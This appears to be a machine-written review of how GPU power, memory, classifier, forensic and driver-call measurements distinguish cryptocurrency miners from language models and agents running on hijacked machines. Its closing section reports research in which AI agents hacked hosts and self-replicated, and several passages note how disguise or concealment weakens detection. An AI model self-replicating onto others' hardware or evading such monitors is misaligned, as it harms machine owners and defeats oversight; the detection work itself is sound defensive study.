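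In a follow-up test on an RTX 4060, *Hidden Risks of Unmonitored GPUs in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Puspa and Chowdhury, 2026) replaced the miner with a program that continuously occupied the card's compute units and memory bandwidth. The video task's frame rate immediately dropped from about 119 to 31 frames a second and stayed there until the program stopped. GPU utilization rose from a moderate level to nearly 100%. The temperature rose from 34 °C at the start of the test and settled at 73 to 74 °C, but the video task had caused some of that increase before the program began.

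A language model would probably slow the video task too, because both need the card's memory bandwidth. With a single agent, the frame rate should fall while the model generates text and recover while the agent waits for a tool. A miner would hold the frame rate down continuously. These predictions extrapolate from the two tests, neither of which included a language model.

Measured profiles of the other kinds of miner are hard to find. Neither of these experiments isolates a memory-bound, Ethash-type miner. Basu ran a Pearl miner on an eight-core server CPU and an Apple M2 but reports only its speed on those two processors.

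CPU measurements give a rough estimate of the extra power a Monero miner would draw. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured server CPUs at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the US. Each 64-core CPU drew about 64 W when idle and 339 W when multiplying large matrices. RandomX, Monero's mining algorithm, is a different load and might draw less, but even half that increase, lasting all day, would be obvious on a power meter at the wall.

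### Language models serving many requests

Prithula and Khan (2026), in *Workload Characterization of Midsize GPU LLM Inference Under High-Concurrency Batching*, ran three language models on an A40, a data-centre card with 48 GB of VRAM. They used two popular serving programs, vLLM and TGI, and kept between 1 and 24 requests in progress. GPU utilization averaged 95% with vLLM and 90% with TGI. It is therefore almost impossible to tell a busy language model from Basu's miner by GPU utilization.

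The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, drew close to 250 W, which Prithula and Khan give as the card's limit. A model with 1 billion parameters drew 184 W under one serving program, TGI, and 214 W under another, vLLM. Prithula and Khan discarded every sample with GPU utilization of 1% or less, so these averages cover only the time a model was working and don't show how much of the time an agent would leave the card idle.

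In the tests, the serving software, vLLM, was set to use up to 90% of the VRAM, about 43 GB, whatever the size of the model. vLLM reserves this memory when it starts, so a small model with 2 GB of weights can occupy as much memory as a much larger one, and would set off an alarm set at 20 GB.

The small model also put more load on the host than expected from theory. With many requests in progress, the CPU couldn't schedule work fast enough to keep the GPU fully used. An owner may therefore see a busy CPU and a partly used GPU even when the whole model fits in VRAM.

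Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Minos*, measured power much more finely, every one to two milliseconds, while an MI300X ran Llama 3.1 8B. One round of inference took about 3.2 seconds. Prefill took the first second and decode the rest, and the two phases had visibly different power patterns. Lowering the card's maximum clock speed from 2,100 to 1,300 MHz slowed prefill but had little effect on decode. This is good evidence that memory limits decode, since a compute-bound job would have slowed with the clock. Rahman and Tajdari also found that decode was memory-bound when they ran GPT-2, a small and much older language model, on an H100 in the configurations they tried.

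The MI300X's power repeatedly spiked above its rated limit throughout the round. Such spikes usually occur when a GPU switches from light to heavy work. Industry design rules allow for them, so a card rated at 700 W may draw twice that for up to 20 microseconds.

An owner can't easily use these spikes to recognize a language model. AMD's ordinary power reading averages over several milliseconds, so Jain and colleagues had to calculate the spikes from a running total of energy use. They also found similar spikes in physics simulations, and they didn't test a miner.

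Their measurements of compute and memory use on an A100 are more worrying for an owner. Llama 3.1 8B fell into a mixed group that used both substantially. Llama 2 7B, handling 32 requests at once, fell into the compute-intensive group, with high compute use and relatively little memory traffic. A plain multiplication of two large matrices, the closest thing in their tests to Pearl mining, fell into the same group.

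A batch of 32 is far below the A100's crossover, so decode should have stayed memory-bound. Prefill probably accounts for much of the difference, because Jain and colleagues averaged over the whole run. An owner who averages readings this way on a busy server could get a profile that looks like a Pearl miner's. Separate readings for prefill and decode would be more useful.

*POLCA*, a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues, found the same separate prompt and token-generation phases on cloud servers at data-centre scale. As Vercellino and colleagues summarize it, inference left about 21% of the available power unused even when many servers were running, while training left about 3% because training servers peak together. By the same reasoning, a group of hijacked machines all mining would raise total power steadily, while agents working independently would rarely peak at the same time.

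*From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs that serve language models as switching rapidly among heavy prefill, lower-power decode, and idle. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate cards. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the decode cards draw flat power and that, for mixture-of-experts models, this power stays below the card's limit. An intruder using a single card would produce the changing pattern, but a card that only decodes could draw power as steadily as one used for mining.

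### One request at a time

An agent that has a model to itself sends one request at a time, and clean measurements of this kind of use are hard to find. Vercellino and colleagues distinguish offline inference, where all requests arrive at once, from online inference, where they arrive at different times. They expect offline inference to run close to the card's power limit and online inference to vary more and draw less power on average. An agent's model would run online, with long gaps between requests.

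The nearest direct measurement comes from Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops*. They ran a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on an A100, giving each three prompts in a row. Power swung by 50 to 150 W during inference, with many abrupt changes. The A100's driver updated its power reading only about every 25 milliseconds, so the readings missed faster changes.

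Jiang and colleagues looked for those faster changes in simulations and found power oscillating millions of times a second. They tentatively trace one of the patterns to the nested loops in matrix multiplication. A Pearl miner also runs such loops, so a faster power meter wouldn't necessarily distinguish mining from inference.

Prithula and Khan also tested the A40 with one request at a time, but their latency figures need interpretation. With TGI, the 8B model's median latency was 335 seconds for one request at a time and 18 seconds for 24 at a time. Taken literally, this would mean that the model responds much faster under heavier load.

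The reported times probably include time spent waiting in line. If the 60 prompts in the LEWIS-60 test set ran one at a time at 11 seconds each, the median wait would be about 330 seconds and the longest about 660. Prithula and Khan report 663 seconds for the slowest 1%. Eleven seconds is also a plausible time for one answer, since the A40's memory limits this model to about 43 tokens a second, or roughly 470 tokens in 11 seconds.

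Prithula and Khan's temperature measurements have a similar problem. The average fell from 67.4 °C with one request in progress to 56.8 °C with 24, and power fell slightly as well. They suggest that batching makes the card work more efficiently, but a run with 24 requests at a time would have finished in under a minute, before the card had fully warmed up, while a run with one at a time would have lasted about 11 minutes.

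Their results show that a single stream of requests can keep an A40 hot and drawing about as much power as a batch does. But Jain and colleagues found that small batches kept power low on the MI300X. The cards differ greatly in size, which may explain the disagreement. An owner can't assume that one agent will draw noticeably less power than a miner, at least on a smaller card while the model is generating text.

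### Stand-ins on an L40S

In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) appear to offer the missing comparison. They recorded an L40S, a 350 W data-centre card, ten times a second while it ran jobs they labelled "training", "inference" and "miner". The training job drew 349 W at nearly 100% utilization. The miner drew 87 W at 0% utilization, with the card's clocks running fast. They conclude that this combination is characteristic of mining.

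However, the "miner" was the same matrix-multiplication program as the training job, under another label, and didn't mine anything. If it had run continuously, it should have produced about the same readings as the training job. Benda and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the card scheduled the work, but they don't explain how this could reduce the reading to zero. The figures look more like those of a program that kept the card awake while calculating almost nothing. A real miner that did this would earn almost nothing, and Basu's miners gave readings of 95% to 100%.

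The "inference" job wasn't a language model either. It was a two-layer network that paused for 40 milliseconds after each batch. If each layer has 2,048 × 2,048 weights, the network has about 8.4 million weights, or 34 MB at four bytes each. They would fit in the L40S's 48 MB cache, so the card wouldn't have to fetch them from VRAM each time. An 8B language model has about a thousand times as many weights, far too many for the cache. The small network also showed 0% utilization, probably because each calculation was too short to register between the pauses.

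Benda and colleagues separate mining from inference by PCIe traffic, which was 41 KB/s for the miner and 627 KB/s for inference. Another of their tests casts doubt on that comparison. A job meant to copy 1 GB repeatedly from the card to the host registered only 603 KB/s, although such copying normally moves gigabytes a second. Either the counter missed nearly all the traffic or the copying didn't run as intended.

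The training job multiplied large matrices without stopping, which makes it a better stand-in for a Pearl miner than the job labelled "miner", and it ran at the card's power limit. A job that simulated an attack on the card's memory also showed 100% utilization but drew only 237 W, because it spent its time waiting for memory. On this card, power draw therefore distinguished a compute-bound job from a memory-bound one, even though GPU utilization was the same for both.

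The same difference might help an owner tell a Pearl miner from a language model during decode. It wouldn't help with an Ethash-type miner, which is memory-bound too. The simulated attack also reads memory in an unusual pattern, so its 237 W is only a rough guide to the power either job would draw.

### Measured values and gaps

Power figures for a loaded model with no requests are even harder to find than figures for a single agent. Idle cards without a model drew 22 W (RTX 5080), 45 W (L40S), 72.5 W (H100) and about 170 W (MI300X). A program that holds memory on the card may stop it from reaching its lowest power state. Benda and colleagues recorded 87 W at 0% utilization, about twice the L40S's idle draw, which suggests that this effect could be large. Until someone measures the power draw of a real model between requests, high memory occupancy is a safer sign of a loaded model than any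 power reading.

None of these studies reports readings from both a real miner and a real language model on the same card. Basu used an MI300X, as did Jain and colleagues, but Jain and colleagues mainly recorded the language model's power, and Basu recorded no power for the miner.

Rahman and Tajdari came closest, recording 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining and 264 of language-model inference. They used the same nine NVML signals on a shared set of nine GPU models, though not every job ran on every card. Their results show how well software can sort the recordings into categories. But the paper doesn't name the mining program or print the readings for each job, so an owner can't look up how much power a miner and a language model each drew on, say, an RTX 5080.

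The inference data for such a comparison would be fairly easy to assemble. Vercellino and colleagues have published their power recordings, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) contains detailed GPU power recordings from inference and fine-tuning. Someone would still need to run several miners on the same cards and record memory, clocks and PCIe traffic as well as power.

In the table below, "gap" means that these studies offer no usable figure. For Ethash-type and Monero miners, every row is a gap.

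| Reading | Miner | Language model serving up to 24 requests (A40) | Language model with one request at a time | Model loaded, no requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | 95–100% (Pearl, RTX 3090 and MI300X) | 90–95% on average, without idle samples | Gap | Gap |
| Memory occupancy | 2.7–3.7 GB (Pearl, same cards) | Up to about 43 GB, by setting | Same setting (A40) | Gap |
| Memory-bandwidth utilization | Below 30% (Pearl); probably a time-based figure on the RTX 3090 | Gap | Gap | Gap |
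| Power draw | Pearl: gap. T-Rex with a video task: up to 90% above the video task alone (RTX 2060) | 184–214 W for a 1B model, near 250 W for 7B and 8B | Swings of 50–150 W (A100) | Gap; idle cards without a model drew 22–170 W |
| Temperature | Gap | Often near 70 °C for the larger models | 67 °C on average (A40) | Gap |
| Clock speeds | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| PCIe traffic | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
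| CPU load | Gap | High enough to hold back the GPU with a 1B model and many requests | Gap | Gap |
| Effect on the owner's own work | Frame rate down 50% (T-Rex, RTX 2060) | Gap | Gap | Gap |

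## Experiments in classifying GPU workloads

Some miners and some language models overlap on most single readings, but software can weigh many readings together. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled recordings to label new ones. Researchers have built classifiers to find miners since at least 2019, and in 2026 two groups tested classifiers on language models. The classifiers usually identify the kind of work correctly, but none of these experiments gives a separate figure for telling mining from language-model inference, so an owner has to work out how far each result applies.

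### Detectors built for miners

*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to detect mining with hardware performance counters, which count events inside a processor, such as failed cache lookups. The researchers recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second while two laptops mined 11 cryptocurrencies and ran 11 other tasks, including video encoding, a 3D game and a molecular simulation. Their best classifier separated mining from the other tasks almost perfectly, even with five-second samples, and identified which coin was being mined about 99% of the time.

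The method works because a miner repeats one algorithm, so the same events recur in similar proportions. Results barely changed when Gangwal and colleagues trained the classifier on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another. But a profile from one processor model did not work on a different one. The tests covered only CPU mining, and Monero at the time used an older algorithm than RandomX.

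Processor counters reveal little about a miner running on a graphics card. In *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (2023), Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth added the card's fan speed, temperature, power and utilization readings and detected 99.86% of GPU miners, according to Tanana's *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024).

Tanana tried fixed rules instead. In the first tests, on a card with 12 GB of VRAM, every miner kept the GPU at least 85% busy with a very steady load and filled at least 96% of the VRAM. A detector based on these patterns then caught eight of ten mining setups and wrongly flagged a benchmark, one of the five legitimate programs tested. These samples are too small to give reliable error rates.

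Full VRAM has also become a less reliable sign of mining. Basu's Pearl miners used at most 3.7 GB, less than a third of that card's memory, while a language-model server may reserve nearly all of it. An owner who still relies on this rule could overlook a miner or mistake language-model inference for mining.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MagTracer*, put a magnetic sensor costing about $3 on the outside of the computer's case. Current in the GPU's power cables creates a magnetic field, which the sensor can pick up without any help from software on the machine. During mining, the field pulsed at a regular rate, because the GPU starts hashes in large batches and each batch causes a pulse. The expected rate is roughly

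f = H / (n × R / r)

where H is the number of hashes per second, n the number of SMs, R the number of registers (small storage slots) in each SM, and r the number of registers each hash needs. A GTX 1080 Ti has 28 SMs with about 65,500 registers each. At 80 registers per hash, it can work on about 22,900 hashes at once. At 33 million hashes a second, the formula predicts about 1,440 pulses a second. Xiao and colleagues get 1,473 after allowing for the way the card groups its threads, and they measured a peak near 1,500.

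The experiments covered 14 GPU models. The detector caught 98.6% of mining recordings on average, and on every card it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.7% of other recordings. When it searched one wide range of frequencies on all cards, instead of calculating the expected rate for each card, it caught only 90% of mining recordings, and its average false-positive rate rose from 0.31% to 2.42%.

Of the 80 ordinary tasks used for comparison, 36 kept GPU utilization above 99%, so the detector was not relying on high utilization alone. Thirteen tasks trained neural networks, but none ran language-model inference.

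The result may not extend to Pearl. Xiao and colleagues removed first the hashing and then the memory reads from Ethash, and the peak disappeared both times. They conclude that the signature requires both heavy calculation and heavy memory reading. Mining any of the six coins they tested involves both, but a Pearl miner does little memory reading. Decode in a language model reads memory heavily but doesn't run batches of identical hashes. Someone would have to measure both Pearl mining and decode to know whether either produces a similar peak.

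### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier to catch people who train AI models in secret, for example to avoid a reporting rule. They included mining and language-model inference for comparison. This purpose determined what they measured and which results they reported.

The 1,404 runs lasted about 117 GPU-hours and produced 445,310 sets of readings. The language models ranged from TinyLlama, with about a billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. The table shows the correct answer for each kind of run at the classifier's first stage and how the run counts in the headline accuracy.

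| Kind of work | Runs | Is it machine learning? | Counted in the headline accuracy as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 867, of which 421 were disguised | Yes | Training |
| Language-model inference | 264 | Yes | Not training |
| Other inference, such as image and speech models | 88 | Yes | Not training |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 | No | Not training |
| Idle GPU | 34 | No | Not training |
| Scientific computing, rendering and other work | 115 | No | Not training |

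The software first cuts each recording into windows. The main results use 30-second windows starting 15 seconds apart, which gave 26,496 windows.

The software calculates 166 features for each window. Most are simple statistics, such as the average, maximum and spread, with 13 for each of the nine signals. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, or how closely a signal resembles itself 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. The rest include ratios between signals, the rate at which memory use grows, regular cycles in power, and the share of time the card is idle.

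A random forest, which is a collection of many decision trees, then assigns the label. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether average power was above some value. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines the trees' predictions. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees.

The version proposed for actual use has two stages. The first forest uses every feature to classify the work as machine learning or not. If it is machine learning, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. The second forest uses only the shape and timing of the signals, not absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Leaving out the absolute levels stops it from learning, for example, that one particular model always takes 40 GB.

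The classifier distinguished training from all other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It recognized 98.9% of training and mistook 3.06% of everything else for training. What that error rate would mean across a whole fleet depends on how much of the fleet's work is training. Mining and inference both count as "not training", so these figures don't measure whether the classifier can tell them apart.

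The first stage is more useful to an owner because its correct output is "yes" for a language model and "no" for a miner. But Rahman and Tajdari don't report its accuracy or any other figure for distinguishing mining from inference. They could calculate one from their existing data.

The 98.2% also mixes easy and hard cases, because it includes nearly all the disguised training. On undisguised work, the classifier averaged 97.6% for workloads it had never seen. It made no mistakes on new runs when it had already learned from similar jobs on the same cards. It could therefore tell the miners in the collection from training, which is some evidence that mining has its own signature.

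That evidence probably doesn't cover Pearl, which launched shortly before the paper appeared. The first forest relies heavily on peak memory, power and sustained tensor-core work, although none of the nine signals measures tensor cores directly. A Pearl miner could resemble AI work in its power and tensor-core use, and a small model in its memory use. The classifier would then have to rely on memory traffic and timing.

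Agents that pause while tools run pose a different problem. In the earlier A100 example, the agent's cycle lasted about 34 seconds, so a 30-second window would usually contain both work and waiting. If a tool ran for several minutes, whole windows would show an idle card with a model in memory. Rahman and Tajdari recorded idle cards, but with no program attached, and their workloads include no agents with tools. They also name multi-user inference serving as a gap.

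Longer windows barely improved accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. Longer windows might help more with an agent, because they would capture its stop-and-go rhythm.

Training data matters as much here as it did for Gangwal and colleagues. A classifier trained only on a gaming card often scored below 50% on data-centre cards, while one trained on eight GPU models scored more than 99% on the ninth, whichever model was left out. An owner would therefore do better with a classifier trained on many cards than one trained on a single spare machine.

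Simple alarms that set a fixed limit on each reading would also lose some accuracy. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% on the same windows. Much of the information lies in combinations that these alarms ignore, such as a certain kind of memory growth together with a certain variation in power.

### Arithmetic intensity is not enough

One simple way to classify a job, based on the roofline model, is by its estimated arithmetic intensity. Rahman and Tajdari tested this on an H100 with 286 configurations that weren't training. In 101 of them, or 35%, the arithmetic intensity fell within the range they had measured for training.

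Prefill with GPT-2 models matched training almost exactly, which makes sense because training begins with the same forward pass. Image models entered the same range when they processed large batches. Decode, by contrast, stayed memory-bound.

The 35% depends on the chosen mix of configurations, which included 115 for prefill and only 30 for decode, all with old, small language models. It therefore doesn't estimate how often real inference looks like training. The sweep does show that the ranges overlap, which is enough to rule out arithmetic intensity as a test on its own.

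The sweep included no miner, but the same objection applies to mining, since a cuPOW miner is compute-bound like prefill and an Ethash-type miner is memory-bound like decode.

### The check at the wall socket

Rahman and Tajdari also checked the card's power readings against an independent meter. They plugged a desktop with an RTX 5080 into a consumer smart plug and recorded both figures once a second during 49 workloads, which included mining and inference. For the undisguised workloads, the best-fitting line was

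wall power = 0.97 × GPU power + 76 W

so an extra 100 W on the card added about 97 W at the wall. The line was typically off by about 38 W. This is a looser match than Enskat and Wiesner found, and an owner of such a desktop shouldn't read much into a gap of 30 or 40 W.

The rest of the computer drew 26 W when the machine was idle. The formula uses 76 W because the processor and other parts also work while the GPU runs a job. In some of the disguised runs, this overhead reached 180 to 230 W, which the GPU readings did not show.

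For an owner, the main advantage of a wall meter is that it would reveal a Monero miner or a language model running on the CPU, although it couldn't tell the two apart.

### A current probe on one GPU

NVML readings are only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving a suspect GPU timed puzzles. Delays may show that the GPU is busy, but they don't identify the job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to identify the job from the electric current alone in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*.

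Researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a data-centre GPU, and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The training and inference runs used 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

The probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure how many watts the card draws. The classifier, again a two-stage random forest, uses 30 features that don't depend on the size of the signal. Most describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and others how regularly the signal rises and falls.

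The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. Unlike the 98.2% in the NVML study, this figure drops when the classifier confuses inference with non-AI work, so it is the closest available result to a test of telling language-model inference from mining.

The experiment still differs from an agent running on stolen hardware, because its "inference" workload was prefill only. For most of the models, the card repeatedly processed eight sequences of 512 tokens at once and never generated any text. An agent's model spends most of its active time generating text (decode), which has a different power pattern from prefill, so a good result for prefill is little evidence of how well the method would work for decode. Gargiulo and Kulp also ran every job in a continuous loop, which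 removed the pauses that an agent would have.

The non-AI work consisted of an idle card and 24 small programs, none of them a miner. Each program repeated one operation, such as sorting numbers or copying memory. Four multiplied matrices, and the one that did so with 8-bit integers is a fair stand-in for the main step of cuPOW. Another read from scattered places in memory, which is a little like Ethash.

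The high accuracy suggests that the probe can distinguish a bare matrix multiplication from a language model, even though the model consists largely of such multiplications, plausibly because a model alternates them with other operations in every layer. But an overall accuracy of 97% leaves about 30 errors, and the four matrix programs account for only 40 recordings, so the probe could have misclassified most of them.

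A real Pearl miner also spends part of each round hashing, generating noise and checking results, and a current probe should be fast enough to show this cycle. The cycle might make Pearl easier to recognize than a bare multiplication, or it might make Pearl look more like the changing work inside a model. Recording a Pearl miner on the same card would be a fairly easy way to find out, and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings for comparison.

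Such a test may not need expensive equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp still got about 95% accuracy after reducing their recordings to about 38,000 readings a second. MagTracer's sensor sampled at nearly the same rate and also picked up the current in the GPU's power cables. A cheap sensor on the case might therefore recognize both miners and language models, although it would pick up more noise than a clamp on the cable.

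In both 2026 studies, deliberate disguise lowered detection, and it also costs the disguised job throughput.

### From the kind of work to permission

The experiments suggest that software can usually tell mining, training, inference and many other jobs apart by their signatures. The evidence is strongest for older miners and AI training, weaker for a model that writes for a single agent, and weakest for Pearl. Experiments with other kinds of measurement also support this conclusion. Gogela (2025) reports recognizing training, inference and mining with high accuracy from calls to the Nvidia driver. Benda and colleagues separated six workloads on an L40S, though they used stand-ins for the miner and the model.

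*Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (2019) describes a classifier that separates illicit from authorized work on supercomputers. It relies on the two having different signatures, so it fails if an intruder runs the same kind of program as legitimate users.

One alternative is to train a classifier only on the owner's normal work and have it flag anything else. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tested this approach with a classifier trained only on power readings from Llama training runs. The classifier clearly distinguished both inference and the training of an image model from those runs. An owner could train a classifier on a machine's usual jobs without collecting examples of every possible miner or agent.

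In the same test, training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, came out close to the Llama runs. This was a success for the study, which aimed to recognize language-model training in general. But it would be a weakness for an owner who runs an approved language model all day, because a second, unapproved model might also look normal.

Finer measurements can narrow the gap but slow the workload. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. It depends on a developer's profiler that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so an owner couldn't leave it on. Even a perfect version would only identify the model, so it wouldn't reveal an intruder sending requests to the approved copy already running.

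## Processes and files on the host

An owner who can log in to the machine can often identify the job from the running programs and the files on disk, rather than from power and memory readings alone. A language model normally leaves far more of this evidence than a miner because it needs more files and software, and an agent also leaves a stream of commands. But most of the extra evidence is lost if the model runs on another machine or if the owner had already installed it.

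### Getting the files onto the machine

A miner is typically one small program with a few settings, such as the address of a pool and the account to pay. Some mining algorithms, such as Ethash and RandomX, need gigabytes of data, but the miner computes this data from a small seed. It therefore doesn't need to download the dataset and can keep it in memory rather than on disk.

A model's weights are the result of training and can't be computed from a seed, so the machine has to download them. The 27-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. That is 432 gigabits, so downloading it over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes at least 432 seconds, or about 7 minutes. A 10 MB mining program would take less than a tenth of a second over the same connection.

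| What the machine fetches | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining program (assumed size) | 10 MB | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 8B model, 4-bit weights | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 27B model, 4-bit weights | 13.5 GB | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 27B model, 16-bit weights | 54 GB | 7.2 minutes | 72 minutes |

The serving program then has to read the weights from disk. At 500 MB a second, reading 54 GB takes 108 seconds. The software itself may add several gigabytes. vLLM depends on a large collection of Python libraries, while the more compact llama.cpp runs without Python.

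A transfer of this size would stand out on a payroll server but might not on a development machine. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on ordinary software projects, each packaged with everything it needed to run. The packages ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB, and a 4-bit copy of the 27B model would fall within that range. The transfer happens only once, so an owner who keeps no traffic records has to look for the files instead.

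### What a model server leaves on disk

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) catalogues the traces left by three programs that run models locally: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. Murtuza copied the disks of clean Windows and Ubuntu machines, installed each program, sent it ten prompts, and compared the disks before and after.

Ollama stores a model as large files whose names are hashes, plus a small index that records which model they belong to. Both stay on disk until someone removes the model. On Linux, the installer creates a user account and a background service, both called "ollama". The log can show when the server started, loaded a model and received requests.

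Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their answers from LM Studio. Ollama kept all ten prompts typed at its command line, but not the answers. When Murtuza used llama.cpp interactively, no prompts reached the disk, so an investigator would have needed a copy of the machine's memory.

An agent would normally send its requests through an API rather than type them. Ollama's prompt history leaves out these requests, but the server log can show that they arrived. LM Studio keeps a separate record of them.

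The model's weights are a more dependable trace than the prompts. Files in llama.cpp's format begin with the letters GGUF, so a search can find them under any name. Their headers also give the model's architecture, size and quantization level. vLLM usually loads a different format, safetensors. An owner should search for both formats, and for any unexplained file of several gigabytes.

Murtuza studied workstations rather than shared servers, didn't test a miner, and assumed that the suspect lacked advanced skills. Murtuza also warns that deliberate concealment can remove many of these traces.

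### Text inside a mining program

With so few files to examine, someone investigating a suspected miner may have to look inside the program. Compiled programs contain readable text, such as error messages and function names, which software can extract in seconds. Basu did this with version 1.6 of alpha-miner, the dominant program for mining Pearl, and reports 4,803 pieces of text related to mining and none of the terms that would suggest an AI framework, such as "vllm", "llama" or "safetensor".

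This supports Basu's conclusion that the miner runs no language model, but doesn't prove it. As Basu acknowledges, developers can strip or obscure such text, so its absence doesn't establish that the code is missing. Basu's listed search terms also omit "gguf".

Basu calculates with 95% confidence that AI-related strings make up at most 0.07% of the total. This adds little, because the calculation treats the strings as a random sample when they are all the readable text from one file. Even a tiny share of that text could also belong to a working inference component.

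The count is puzzling because Basu gives 4,803 as both the number of mining-related strings and the number of identifiable strings of any kind. The figure probably includes some general text, since almost every program contains text unrelated to its purpose.

An owner can learn more from the words that are present. "Gemm" and "cublas" refer to matrix multiplication and also occur in AI software, so an owner can't use them to tell a Pearl miner from a model server. But "jackpot", Pearl's name for the value that has to meet the target, would be hard to explain in a model server.

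Basu also suggests that companies that rent out GPUs could recognize miners by their constant high utilization and low data traffic. This might distinguish mining from training, which usually reads data throughout the run. It works less well for inference, because a model server also reads little from disk once it has loaded the weights.

### One steady process or many short ones

A miner usually runs as a single process (one running copy of a program). An agent keeps starting new processes because almost every command it runs is a separate program.

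Zheng and colleagues recorded a coding agent's activity once a second on a 24-core machine during 144 coding tasks. The agent, Claude Code, used a cloud model for 33 of them and an open model on a local GPU for the other 111. The agent program held about 185 MB of memory. When it ran tests or installed software, memory use rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB and then fell back. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average.

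These bursts typically lasted one or two seconds, so a monitor that checks once a minute would miss most of them. Average CPU use was low, at 13.2% of a single core with the cloud model and 7.6% with the local one. A Monero miner would keep most of the 24 cores busy all the time. An alarm on CPU load would therefore catch the miner but probably miss the agent.

The agent's behaviour was hard to predict. Three attempts at the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different solutions. But in 97% of the tasks with the local model, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times.

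No fixed list of commands would identify every agent. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the mix of shell commands changes substantially with the task. *AgentLens* compared ten frameworks for building agents and found that most tool calls put a heavy load on the CPU in nine of them. In two of the frameworks, more than half of the calls went through the framework's own code instead of running as direct shell commands, so a monitor that records only shell commands would miss part of what those agents do.

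An agent on a hijacked machine would run different commands from a coding agent, but I expect it would also have one long-lived program that starts many short-lived ones at irregular intervals. That would be strange on a server that normally runs a single database, but would look ordinary on a programmer's computer.

This pattern can show that an agent is present, but not where its model runs. The agent program used nearly the same amount of memory with the cloud model (183 MB) as with the local one (188 MB), and the agent started new processes in both cases. The local model's effect on the CPU is less clear. Zheng and colleagues describe a steady load between tool calls in one passage but attribute almost all the load to the tool calls in another.

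### Calls to the graphics driver

A program that uses an Nvidia card depends on Nvidia's driver, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF*, Gogela (2025) used calls to this driver to identify what a program was doing. Gogela, of the security company Trend Micro, presented the method at the Linux Plumbers Conference in Tokyo.

eBPF is a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. Gogela attached such programs to the driver and recorded which functions each job called, in what order, how often and at what times. Together, these records form a fingerprint of the job. The method doesn't require any change to the program under observation.

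Gogela tried it on machine-learning training, inference and cryptocurrency mining, and reports that the fingerprints were distinct, reproducible and highly accurate. Few other experiments include both mining and inference. But the abstract gives no accuracy percentage, number of runs or false-alarm rate. It also leaves out which programs and cards were used, and whether the inference involved a language model. The miners can't have included Pearl, which didn't launch until 2026.

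A monitor could plausibly tell mining from inference by a program's calls to the graphics card's kernel driver, because the two jobs prepare the card differently. A model server has to reserve space for the weights and the KV cache and copy tens of gigabytes onto the card, while a miner usually needs much less space. After this preparation, a program can usually send work to an Nvidia card without calling the driver each time. Much of the useful information may therefore come in the first minute or two, and a monitor that starts later could miss it.

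The driver also can't show what the card is calculating. *Extending eBPF to GPU Device Contexts* (2025), the abstract of another Linux Plumbers Conference talk, points out that tools of this kind treat the GPU as a black box and give little information about stalls or memory traffic. A Monero miner or a model running entirely on the CPU might make no calls to the graphics driver.

### Models on compromised hosts

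Two research groups have had AI agents break into machines and install working models on them. Their accounts show what such an installation leaves behind, although neither group set out to measure detection.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, 2026) reports tests of several models, including one with 27 billion parameters that ran on a single A100. A successful run left the weights, the vLLM server and the agent program on the new host, with the server answering requests. The weights of a larger model, with 122 billion parameters, were about 119 GB and would take about 16 minutes to transfer at 1 Gbit/s.

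Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. On a fast connection, the transfer would take only part of that time, and installing, starting and checking the software would take the rest. A miner needs much less preparation, so an owner has less time to notice it before it starts mining.

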